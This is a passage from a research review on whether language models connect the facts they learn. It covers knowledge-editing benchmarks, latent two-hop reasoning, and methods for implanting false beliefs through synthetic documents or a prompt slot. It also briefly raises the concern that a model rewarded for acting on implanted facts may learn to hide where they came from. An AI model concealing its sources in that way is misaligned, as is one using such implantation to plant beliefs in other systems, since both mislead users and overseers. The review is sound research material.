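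Researchers could also look for a hidden link by measuring how quickly a model learns the reversed fact. After fine-tuning a model on "Mara Ellison directed *The Salt Road*", they could train it on the reversed sentence and on equally new sentences that pair familiar films with the wrong directors. If it learned the true reversals faster, the first round of training must have left some trace of them, though one too weak to affect its answers. Equal speed would be good evidence that there was no hidden link.

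For models such as GPT-5, the main uncertainty is what the training data contains. Berglund and colleagues suggested searching the training text of open models for facts that appear in only one order. Such a study would need to compare facts whose two entities appear about equally often, so that the reversed question doesn't also start from a more obscure name. If models answered reversed questions about these facts well, they would have to be connecting the two directions themselves.

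A different test is needed to show whether a model that answers in both directions has one record or two. Researchers could take a model that answers both questions about *The Salt Road* and its director, Mara Ellison, and retrain it only on sentences that put the director's name first, such as "Jonas Veld directed *The Salt Road*; Mara Ellison directed *Low Water*". They would then ask it who directed *The Salt Road*. A model with one record should answer Jonas Veld, while a model with two should still answer Mara Ellison.

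## Whether failed edits show a fault in the model or in the edit

Knowledge edits are an appealing test of integration because an experimenter can change one fact and see whether the right other answers change with it. Suppose an edited model names Jonas Veld as the new director of *The Salt Road* but still gives Tromsø as the director's birthplace. The fault may be in the edit, so the failure is poor evidence about facts the model learned in the ordinary way.

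### Six kinds of ripple effect

Early studies of editing checked that a model gave the new answer under several wordings and that unrelated facts stayed the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, also checked what follows from the edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half are recent additions to the database and half are deliberate falsehoods. One example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

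| Category | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow from the edit by a rule | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Facts that lead to the edit from another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
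| Subject aliasing | The same fact under another name | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Other right answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is still the same |

The first four categories test whether an edit spreads far enough, and the last two test whether it spreads too far. Changing the birthplace of the film's director from Tromsø to Ghent would fall under compositionality I.

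Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked for the fact itself, and only questions about facts the model already knew. Even so, three methods that alter weights, including ROME and its successor MEMIT, averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy on models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. The best method left the weights unchanged and, before each question, asked the model to imagine that the new fact was true. With a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, it beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. With GPT-3, it averaged 78% to 90%, depending on the type of edit.

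These models are long out of date, but the result fits the view that models connect facts when they use them. Even with the fact supplied in the context, GPT-3 passed only 31% of the logical generalisation tests for popular subjects. It declined to answer 49 of 100 sampled logical questions. The benchmark counts that as failure, although someone asked to imagine a false fact may reasonably say they don't know what else would be true.

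If a weight edit misses a related fact, the model should keep its old answer about that fact. LLaMA did so in only 20.5% of a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits. In 45% it gave a reply such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. So the edits did affect related facts, but they mostly damaged the answers instead of updating them.

### Chains of facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edits with questions that require chaining two to four facts. One question is in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original chain runs from Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, and another moves his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the answer becomes Beijing.

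Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could recall every unedited fact. They worded each question in three ways and counted it as answered if the model got any one of them right. Without written reasoning, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions before editing and at most 8.0% afterwards. Poor recall of the new facts explains the failures least well for the editing method MEMIT, because the edited model recalled 96.2% of those facts but answered only 7.0% of the chained questions. Zhong and colleagues concluded that such methods "hard code" new facts instead of integrating them.

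GPT-J's score before editing may overstate its ability to combine facts, so the edits may not be to blame for all of the fall from 40.5% to 8.0%. Ordinary text may mention WALL-E, Pixar and Emeryville together, so GPT-J could have answered the original question without combining facts. No ordinary text connects WALL-E with Beijing, so it could not have answered the edited question the same way.

Written reasoning helped. With it, GPT-J answered 19.9% of the questions correctly after ROME edits, compared with 39.5% before editing. On a second set of questions, about real changes such as a new British prime minister, accuracy after MEND edits was 38.2% with written reasoning and 16.0% without it.

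Zhong and colleagues also built MeLLo, a system that stores edits in a memory outside the model. The model breaks a question into simpler ones and gives a provisional answer to each. A search then finds the stored edit closest to that simpler question, and the model changes its answer if the edit contradicts it. GPT-J answered 38.9% of questions correctly when the memory held the edits for one question, almost as many as before editing. It answered 14.2% correctly when the memory held the edits for 3,000 questions, partly because the search had to pick the right edit from many more. The outside memory corrects the answers but doesn't make the facts in the weights more connected.

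### Edits that spread to the wrong facts

The weight edits in RippleEdits changed many answers, but often not the ones that logically had to change. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* that how far an edit spreads to a related fact depends on how similarly the two facts respond to changes in the weights.

The *gradient* of an answer's probability is a list with one number per weight, showing how the probability would change if that weight increased slightly. Write $P_x$ and $P_y$ for the probabilities of the answers to two questions. If an edit changes the weights $\theta$ by a small step $\eta\,\nabla_\theta P_x$, which raises $P_x$, then the other probability changes by about

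$$\Delta P_y \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta P_x \cdot \nabla_\theta P_y$$

The change is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions and zero if they are at right angles. The formula doesn't depend on whether one fact follows from the other. ROME and MEMIT don't take plain gradient steps, so this is only a rough guide for them.

Qin and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients for an original fact and a related one, using GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. This similarity correlated with the success of ripple effects at up to 0.85. Their main example is an edit that changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria. The edited models also complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", because a statement and its negation have very similar gradients. Asked which language he speaks, the models may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". In a bilingual model,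 the English and Chinese gradients for the same fact had a similarity near zero, and edits in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other.

These results count against a strict version of the separate-entries view, since editing one fact affects others. But they don't support integrated knowledge either, because the edit spreads according to how the model computes its answers, even to a statement that the new fact contradicts. Qin and colleagues caution that they found only a correlation. They also used only methods that rewrite selected weights, so other kinds of training might spread facts differently.

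### Edits with no determinate consequences

All these tests assume that someone can determine what should change after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this is often impossible. For example, if an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, they could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't specify which. Similarly, if the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, they could live in many other places. Hase and colleagues expect this problem whenever an edit denies a true fact without specifying a complete alternative.

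RippleEdits has the same difficulty. Under the benchmark's sixth category, an edit that makes Carminowe Prince's brother should leave Prince's mother the same. But Cohen and colleagues also describe a rule that siblings have the same mother. If the two are full brothers, at least one of them must have a different mother than before, and the edit doesn't specify which. They might also be half-brothers. A model could therefore fail either test and still represent the family consistently.

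Scientific falsehoods have much wider consequences. Suppose an experimenter teaches a model that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Someone has to choose the strength of the new force. If it keeps the Earth's year at 365 days, objects on Earth weigh roughly 23,500 times more (the Earth's distance from the Sun divided by the Earth's radius), treating the Earth's mass as if it were all at the centre. If it keeps weights the same, the Sun's pull is 23,500 times too weak to hold the Earth in its present orbit. A model that leaves both the year and people's weight unchanged has made a mistake, but no single set of answers is correct, because the edit doesn't specify the force's strength.

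Where the consequences are uncertain, Hase and colleagues think a model should adjust its probabilities as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. They built an artificial world in which this ideal has an exact answer, and trained a model with 83 million weights on 204 million tokens about it. In this world, people's occupations depend on where they studied:

$$p(\text{job} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school} \mid \text{person})$$

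For example, suppose an edit makes it 95% certain that someone attended a new school instead of the old one. If 80% of people from the new school become politicians, compared with 10% from the old one, the probability that this person is a politician should rise to $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.765$.

The edited model learned the new school every time. But when the new school should have changed the most likely answer to another question about the same person, the model got that answer right only 1% of the time. This is a clear failure in the artificial world, where occupation depends only on the school. In the real world, someone who had often read that a woman was a Hollywood producer could sensibly still believe it after learning that she went to a different university. The model was also tiny, and Hase and colleagues expect that a larger one might do better.

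They give three possible causes for a failed edit:

- The editing method may be at fault.
- The model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent.
- The model may be imitating the various authors of its training text instead of holding beliefs of its own, so that the edit changes what one imagined author would write but not what another would.

They add that ordinary training doesn't teach a model to revise its beliefs, because the training text doesn't change. So there is little reason to expect a few steps of training on one sentence to produce a sensible revision.

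### Forty thousand documents about one falsehood

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided much of the indeterminacy by describing a whole world for each false fact. Each description runs to several paragraphs and covers background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. For the inverse cube law, it can settle whether the length of the year changes. They wrote descriptions for 24 false facts in four groups:

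| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Earlier events | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Contradictions of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They put each fact into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in three ways. The first was a prompt, the most convincing of 20 that another model had written. The second was AlphaEdit, a method that edits weights directly. The third was fine-tuning on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that were all consistent with the false fact.

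To test *generality*, Slocum and colleagues set tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. After teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompt and the documents both usually led the model to use the false fact, though less often when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to break each description into the single-sentence edits it takes.

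To test *robustness*, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, but the model trained on documents usually kept it. I don't think the prompted model's failure to keep the claim is evidence of fragmentation, because its weights still held the true fact and it had no good reason to prefer the prompt. In a separate test on another model, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning hardly weakened the beliefs that the documents had created.

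To test *internal representation*, they trained a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones, then applied it to the new facts. After either the prompt or the documents, the probe usually classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes to find any direction in the hidden states that separated the two kinds, including on facts the probes had not seen. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Identifying a false fact this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the probes may have picked up on peculiarities of the synthetic documents, which used more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

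Training on documents worked least well for facts that contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the same model to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. The old law was evidently still in the weights, and which law the model used depended on the task. This resembles Lewis's two maps of Princeton, and the way people can remember a correction but still reason from the original report. It also fits the third explanation given by Hase and colleagues, since a physics student and a critic of a dubious text would write different things.

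Fine-tuning on the documents worked for most of the other facts, which shows that it can give a new fact wide effects. Poor results with narrower edits therefore don't show a general inability in the model. But training on 40,000 documents is a much larger intervention than editing one fact. The documents also describe the fact's consequences in many contexts, so the model may have learned some of them directly instead of working them out. Slocum and colleagues found that variety in the documents mattered a great deal and that paraphrases of the description generalised less well. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect with varied biographies.

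### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

If models fail to revise their beliefs because they were never trained to, training might help. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts. Each document came after a prompt that stated its fact in a labelled slot. They then used the slot to state false facts that the model had not been trained on, and asked it questions that depended on those facts.

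An answer counted only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this *belief rate* rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and to 0.86 after 10,000. The 0.09 understates how well the original model used facts, because when it went along with a fact in the prompt, it almost always said where the fact came from, which counted as a failure. Part of the increase is therefore a change in whether the model names its source.

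The trained model also drew consequences from new facts. It did nearly as well as models trained on documents about the particular fact when answering questions about causes and making rough estimates, except for events after the training data ended. It was weaker when the user pushed back. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so the model may have learned the style of these falsehoods as well as how to use them.

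A further round of training rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the slot, which raised the belief rate again. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, because the model may have learned to hide the source without believing the fact any more deeply. As a check, they searched a readout of the model's middle layers for words such as "false" and "mistaken", which were no more common for false facts in the slot than for true ones. More important for integration, one set of weights can learn to draw out the consequences of a newly supplied fact, as long as the fact stays in the context.

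### Facts that a model can state but not use

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, a preprint by a single author, locates the fault of ordinary fine-tuning more precisely. After an edit makes Jonas Veld the director of *The Salt Road*, two different two-hop questions might use the new fact:

- "Where was the director of *The Salt Road* born?" uses Veld as the bridge entity. The answer, Ghent, is something the model already knew about him.
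- "Who directed Lena Hart's favourite film?", if the model already knows that her favourite film is *The Salt Road*, has Veld himself as the answer.

Plain fine-tuning does well on the second kind, with 81% to 89% correct, because it has trained the model to produce that very name. The position of the edited fact matters so much that *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) sets up separate tests for edits to the first and second fact in a chain. Shi concentrates on 213 MQuAKE questions of the first kind, asked without written reasoning:

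| Correct answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the fact and six paraphrases | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning with added reasoning questions | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Shi's method | 71% | 62% | 63% |
| The unedited model, with its original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |

The fine-tuned models stated the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, and the unedited models knew 86% to 91% of the second facts. Adding practice in reasoning didn't help overall. The failure therefore had to be in how the model went from the new fact to the second one.

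To find where the failure occurs, Shi replaced the hidden state at the bridge. In the film example, the question contains the phrase "the director of *The Salt Road*", and the model's hidden state at the end of that phrase should represent Veld. The experimenter runs the original model on "This is about Jonas Veld" and copies its hidden state at the end of his name from one of the middle layers. They then run the fine-tuned model on the question and, at the same layer, overwrite the hidden state at the end of the phrase with the copy. The weights and the question stay the same. If the model now answers "Ghent", its later layers can still get from Veld to his birthplace, and the problem was the hidden state they had received.

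On Qwen2.5, using one wording of each question, replacement raised the baseline methods' scores from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the improvement depended on inserting the right entity. When Shi put the old entity back at the bridge in models trained with the new method, their scores fell from 51–53% to 12–31%. However, replacement gave 68% in the unedited model, so fine-tuning seems to have done other damage too.

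Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the new name at the end, while the second step needs a representation of the new entity from the middle layers onwards. Shi's method trains for both:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + w\,(L_{\text{read}} + L_{\text{keep}}), \qquad L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\|h_t - e_t\|^2}{\|e_t\|^2}$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual error in predicting the training text. In the film example, $h_t$ is the edited model's hidden state at layer $t$ after "the director of *The Salt Road*", and $e_t$ is the original model's hidden state after reading Veld's name. $L_{\text{keep}}$ penalises changes to the corresponding states for a few other films, and $w$ sets the weight of both terms. In Qwen2.5, the distance between the bridge and the new entity at layer 24 was 0.70 before editing. Plain fine-tuning increased it slightly, to 0.79, while Shi's method reduced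 it to 0.16 without any two-hop questions in its training data.

The 71% calls for some caution. Under a stricter rule that rejects answers naming the bridge or the old answer, the score on Qwen2.5 falls to 50%, against 35% for the unedited model. The edited and original chains also end in different facts, which may not be equally easy. And the edits still change answers they should leave alone. After training with Shi's method, Qwen2.5 kept only 66% of its correct answers about other subjects with the same relation, though it kept even fewer, 42%, after plain fine-tuning.

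AlphaEdit did better here than in Slocum and colleagues' tests. The edited models kept 93% to 99% of those neighbouring answers and got 46% to 53% of the 213 questions right. But they got only 2% to 12% right when the question didn't name the subject of the edited fact and the model had to infer it first. Whether a direct edit to the weights looks integrated therefore depends on which consequences the experimenter tests.

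### What failed edits imply about ordinary training

An edited fact is not typical of the facts a model has learned. It usually comes from a handful of sentences and has to displace an old fact, while a well-known fact appears in many texts alongside related ones. The narrow training is a likelier cause of failed edits than competition with the old fact. Competition can't be the whole explanation, because Shi found the same problem with invented people, who had no old facts to displace. After fine-tuning linked each person to a real place or thing, two models answered only 11% and 17% of questions about that place or thing when the questions didn't name it, and about two-thirds when they did.

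Tests on edited facts therefore make models' ordinary knowledge look more fragmented than it is. On the 213 questions, Qwen2.5 combined facts learned through fine-tuning 30% of the time, compared with 54% for facts from its original training.

That 54% still leaves many failures that no edit caused. In another test, Shi took pairs of facts that Qwen2.5 already knew and retrained it on the first fact with the new method, adding no information. Its accuracy on questions that combined the two rose from 75% to 89%, while plain fine-tuning on the same text reduced it to 57%. Ordinary training had evidently left the model able to state some facts but not to use them reliably in the next step of reasoning. Better training on a single fact could repair much of this fragmentation.

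Successful edits are no better than failed ones as evidence of how a model's existing facts are connected. After training on thousands of documents about a world in which Veld directed the film, a model might give Ghent as the director's birthplace because the documents built the link, even if the model had never connected Mara Ellison's film with Tromsø. Original training may build links for famous facts in the same way, through many texts that mention their consequences. If so, facts that appeared in only a few sentences should behave more like Shi's fine-tuned facts, which the models could repeat almost perfectly but usually failed to use.

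## Whether models can combine two facts without writing out the steps

If a model has to say immediately where the director of *The Salt Road* was born, without her name appearing in the text, its layers have to link who she is to where she was born. A correct answer might then show that the model can combine facts stored in its weights without help from the context.

But a model can pass this test without combining the two facts. Suppose someone asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. The model may have seen Johansson's name near "United States" so often that it links the two directly. It may also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

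### Questions without shortcuts

The example comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024). Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to remove both shortcuts. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and kept a question only if no document mentioned both its starting entity and its answer. They also left out questions whose wording gives away the bridge, as "University of Washington" does for the United States.

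To catch guesses, they asked each model the same question with the key detail missing, for example with "the person" in place of the actress's name. If the model got both versions right, they dropped the question for that model. They then counted correct answers among the remaining questions for which the model could give both facts separately. The best two of the 41 models scored:

| Model | Country as bridge | Year as bridge | All questions |
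|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The last column is low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge, while only 166 have a country. It is therefore a poor guide to how often models combine facts in general. Comparing countries with years is more informative, because the models knew both facts in each case. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it answered 92.8% of all the questions.

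Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better with countries because training texts more often present facts about a country together. They also found that one small model, Mistral 7B, represented the bridge entity in its hidden states more often when that entity was a country.

Shortcuts make a large difference to scores. On a similar set of questions without these safeguards, models scored about three times as high on average. The safeguards aren't perfect, since nobody outside the companies can search the training data of GPT-4o or Claude. For OLMo 7B, an open model, the researchers could check every training sequence. They found 110 questions for which it knew both facts at some point in training and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, although the starting entity and the answer had never appeared in the same sequence. That rate is low, but the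 correct answers are good evidence that even a small model sometimes combines facts.

All 41 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't estimate what current models can do. A newer model, Qwen3-8B, answered about half of Shi's unedited two-hop questions, but those came from MQuAKE, which doesn't exclude shortcuts.

### Invented facts and real ones

Invented facts rule out these shortcuts more completely, because no earlier text can contain them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models on 693 two-fact chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and each chain's two facts appeared in separate documents. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn the task. The models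 were then tested on two-hop questions about the other 243 chains.

The four models usually succeeded when they wrote out the steps, but without them all four, including GPT-4o, did no better than chance. The two open models assigned the right city about the same probability as a random city from another question, so there was no sign of even a weak connection.

The model may fail because it stores the two facts in the wrong order. If it can look up Hay's birthplace only in an early layer but identifies Hay as Russ's spouse in a later one, it is too late for the lookup. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the chains would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be near 50%. They also forced the order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy stayed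 at chance.

The result changed when only the first fact was invented. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and could already recall that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps. It could recall only about 65% of the second facts, so it probably answered about 30% of the questions for which it had both facts. Shi's similar test with invented people also gave low scores.

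No document had linked the fictional people to these answers, so a memorised pairing can't explain the 20%. But Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one natural fact made such a difference. They suggest that a model trained on separate facts learns to produce "Hay" as an answer and to read "Hay" in a question, but not to use the answer as if it had read it in a question. Wang and Sun proposed a similar mismatch to explain the reversal curse. Such a mismatch could explain why models fail to combine two invented facts, but not by itself why a model can combine a newly learned fact with what it knows about Scala's creator.

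### The order of the two steps

In the usual account of how a model answers a two-hop question, earlier layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it to find the answer. This order follows from the design, because information passes through the layers once per token. If the model identifies the bridge entity too late, no layers remain to look up the second fact. Researchers have improved models' answers by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which would give the model more layers for the second step.

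Anthropic's 2025 analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku fits this account, since the model went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. But according to Balesni and colleagues, the analysis also found shortcut routes alongside the two-step one. Both kinds of route may therefore contribute to a single correct answer.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge the account for longer chains. They used MQuAKE questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. To read a hidden state, they copied it into a separate prompt in place of a name and let the model describe what the name referred to. If the model described Texas, they counted Texas as readable from that hidden state. For Llama 3, the average earliest layers at which they could read each entity were:

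| Facts in the chain | First bridge entity, read at the end of the starting name | Final answer, read at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Liu and colleagues found that with two facts, the bridge became readable before the answer, as the usual account predicts. With three facts, the answer came before the second bridge, which was first readable at layer 7.4 on average. With four, the answer came before even the first bridge. They conclude that a model recalls likely entities in parallel across the question and that attention in later layers selects among them.

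The early answer could be partly a guess. The end of a long question often narrows the possibilities, for example to continents or official languages, and MQuAKE has no filter for common answers. An entity can also be readable from the hidden states without affecting the output. To test its effect, Liu and colleagues disrupted hidden states at different positions. In GPT-J, disrupting early layers at the end of the question did more harm than disrupting the starting entity, but in the stronger Llama 3 it did much less. Llama 3 therefore seems to have relied more on working forward from the starting entity. The experiments cover only these two models, both small and old.

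### A fact the later layers can't use

A model may identify the bridge in time and still fail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this in small transformers trained from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities. In training, 5% of the facts appeared only individually. The other 95%, here called *practised* facts, appeared both individually and combined in about 274,000 two-hop examples.

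The models learned all the facts, but they could answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact was practised:

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

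Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to what different layers learn to do. Suppose a model learns "Mara Ellison was born in Tromsø" only as a separate sentence. Its lower layers learn to map her name to Tromsø, and its upper layers only have to turn that result into the output word. In the question about the director of *The Salt Road*, the lower layers instead identify Mara Ellison. The upper layers then have to map her to Tromsø, which they have never learned to do, because the fact is stored in lower layers that have already run.

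Several experiments support this explanation. For single facts, a simple linear formula could predict the final hidden state almost perfectly from the one at layer 5, where the bridge entity becomes readable in two-hop questions, so the upper layers were doing little more than a linear transformation. For two-hop questions, the same kind of formula was much less accurate. Training the upper layers on the reserved facts, with hidden states instead of words as input, made the models much better at using those facts as the second step, even though this extra training included no two-hop questions.

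The looped model in the table is another remedy. It passes the text through the same layers twice, so a fact stored once is available in both passes. Looped models also did fairly well on sentences made from Wikidata, where a GPT-style looped model answered 79% of questions with an unpractised second fact and 66% of those with two unpractised facts.

This research could explain Balesni and colleagues' puzzle. Ordinary texts may well have combined the fact of who created Scala with other facts, so a large model could have learned to reach it from an internal representation of Scala, whereas Hay's birthplace appeared only on its own. The contrast between countries and years may have a similar cause, if texts often lead from a description of a country to a fact about it but rarely from someone's birth year to that year's Nobel laureate. But nobody has tested this explanation on those models.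 It also seems to conflict with Shi's finding that fine-tuned models did better when the new fact came second, unless the models were only repeating a name they had been trained to produce.

### Direct links that nobody taught

Even a correct answer to a completely new combination doesn't prove that the model went through the bridge entity. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models on single facts and on sequences that repeated each bridge entity, much like the identity sentences Ma and colleagues used to counter the reversal curse. The models could answer two-hop questions even though the training data contained none.

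One of these models had a single layer, which leaves no room for two steps. It scores a candidate answer $c$ by adding up a contribution from each part of the question:

$$\text{score}(c) = W_{a,c} + W_{r_1,c} + W_{r_2,c}$$

Here $a$ is the starting entity, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two relations, and $W$ is a table of learned numbers. The bridge entity $b$ isn't in the question, so it adds nothing to the score. The relations only select the right kind of answer, such as a city. The model can pick the correct city, $c$, only if $W_{a,c}$ links $a$ directly to it.

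As in Ma and colleagues' proof, the link forms because training tends to produce compact tables. Here, the most compact table has similar rows of numbers for $a$ and $b$. The second fact links $b$ to $c$, so $a$ becomes linked to $c$ as well. The link between $a$ and $c$ doesn't form without the repetitions.

The method works less well as the number of combinations grows. Several kinds of transformer answered almost all the two-hop questions when each starting entity had only one possible first relation, but their accuracy fell steadily as the number of possible first relations rose to nine. A standard GPT-2 model has enough layers for two steps, but its accuracy declined in much the same way as the one-layer model's, which suggests that it relied on similar links.

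These results weaken the evidence from tests that exclude shortcuts. Yang and colleagues could check that no document mentions both the starting entity and the answer, but that doesn't rule out a direct link that training built from separate documents. Such a link also makes it harder to distinguish connected facts from separate ones. The link from $a$ to $c$ depends on both facts during training, but afterwards the model can answer without recalling either.

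### An ability that rose and then declined

Many controlled experiments on two-hop questions train a model to predict only the answer in each sentence, whereas developers train language models to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, examined whether this difference matters. Their artificial world had two separate groups, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts about them. The training data included all 10,000 facts, but its two-hop sentences concerned only the first group. The main test used two-hop questions about the second group, whose entities had never linked two facts in a training sentence.

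Neither a standard eight-layer transformer nor a plain looped model ever answered more than 1.2% of these questions correctly. The looped models of Zhang and colleagues had seen about seven two-hop examples per practised fact, while this looped model had seen only two, which may explain the difference.

Zhang and Chen therefore designed their own looped model. After the first pass, it feeds its prediction of the bridge entity into the second pass, in the same form as a name it reads in a text. This is a little like written reasoning, except that the name never appears in the output. The model reached 99% accuracy and stayed there when they trained it only on answers. When they trained it on every token, accuracy reached 78% on average but ended at 49%, with final figures ranging from 14% to 86% across the six runs.

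At the end of training, the model still remembered the facts. It answered every single-fact question about the second group correctly, so a test of single facts would not have detected the loss in two-hop accuracy. In nearly all runs, it also still found the right bridge for at least 86% of the two-hop questions. Supplying the correct bridge raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the loss was in the second step, getting from the bridge to the answer.

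One possible cause was that the model memorised accidental patterns. After "Mara Ellison's mother's", any fact about the mother could follow, but a training set contains only some of the possible continuations, and a model can lower its error by memorising which ones appear. To remove this incentive, the researchers trained the model to give every possible continuation the same probability. Accuracy then reached 93% but still fell to 58%. It stayed at 99% or above only when they also trained the model to predict just the answer in two-hop sentences. They don't know why learning to predict the other words damages the second step.

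The experiment shows that a model can keep two facts while losing the ability to combine them. It does not establish that commercial models gain and lose this ability in the same way, because the decline occurred in a tiny model with an unusual design and one sentence pattern, and the standard transformer never had the ability.

### Related documents in the same training sequence

It also matters whether both facts appear in the same training document. When Balesni and colleagues put both invented facts of a chain in one document, Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions without written steps. The model may not have been combining the facts, because a model trained on Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ. It also answered some questions correctly when both facts were in its prompt among ten unrelated chains, where it had no such learned pairing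 to rely on.

Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, used real Wikipedia articles to test the effect of document packing. Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence to save computation. The researchers packed together articles that a benchmark listed for the same question, some relevant and some distracting, then trained the models to write out the articles they needed from memory before answering.

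Grouping helped up to a point. With six articles per sequence, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on one benchmark rose from 62.3% to 79.2%. For Gemma 2 2B on another benchmark, the details of the grouping made a clear difference:

| Training sequences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One article | 58.6% |
| Two articles, regrouped after each pass through the data | 63.7% |
| Four articles, regrouped | 64.6% |
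| Ten articles, regrouped | 57.7% |
| Two articles, always the same pair in the same order | 57.0% |

The benefit almost disappeared when the model could not use one article while processing the other. Keeping the same pairs throughout was slightly worse than not grouping articles at all, perhaps because the model came to depend on one article to recall the other. Varying the pairs seems to help for the same reason that varying the wording and order helped with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

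The models wrote out what they recalled, so these results don't show that grouping helps a model combine facts within its layers. Much of the gain may come from recall, since grouping made the models better at choosing the right articles and, in small groups, usually better at reproducing them accurately. The researchers also knew which articles belonged together, while developers preparing ordinary training data have no lists of related articles.

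### Telling a general ability from learned pairings

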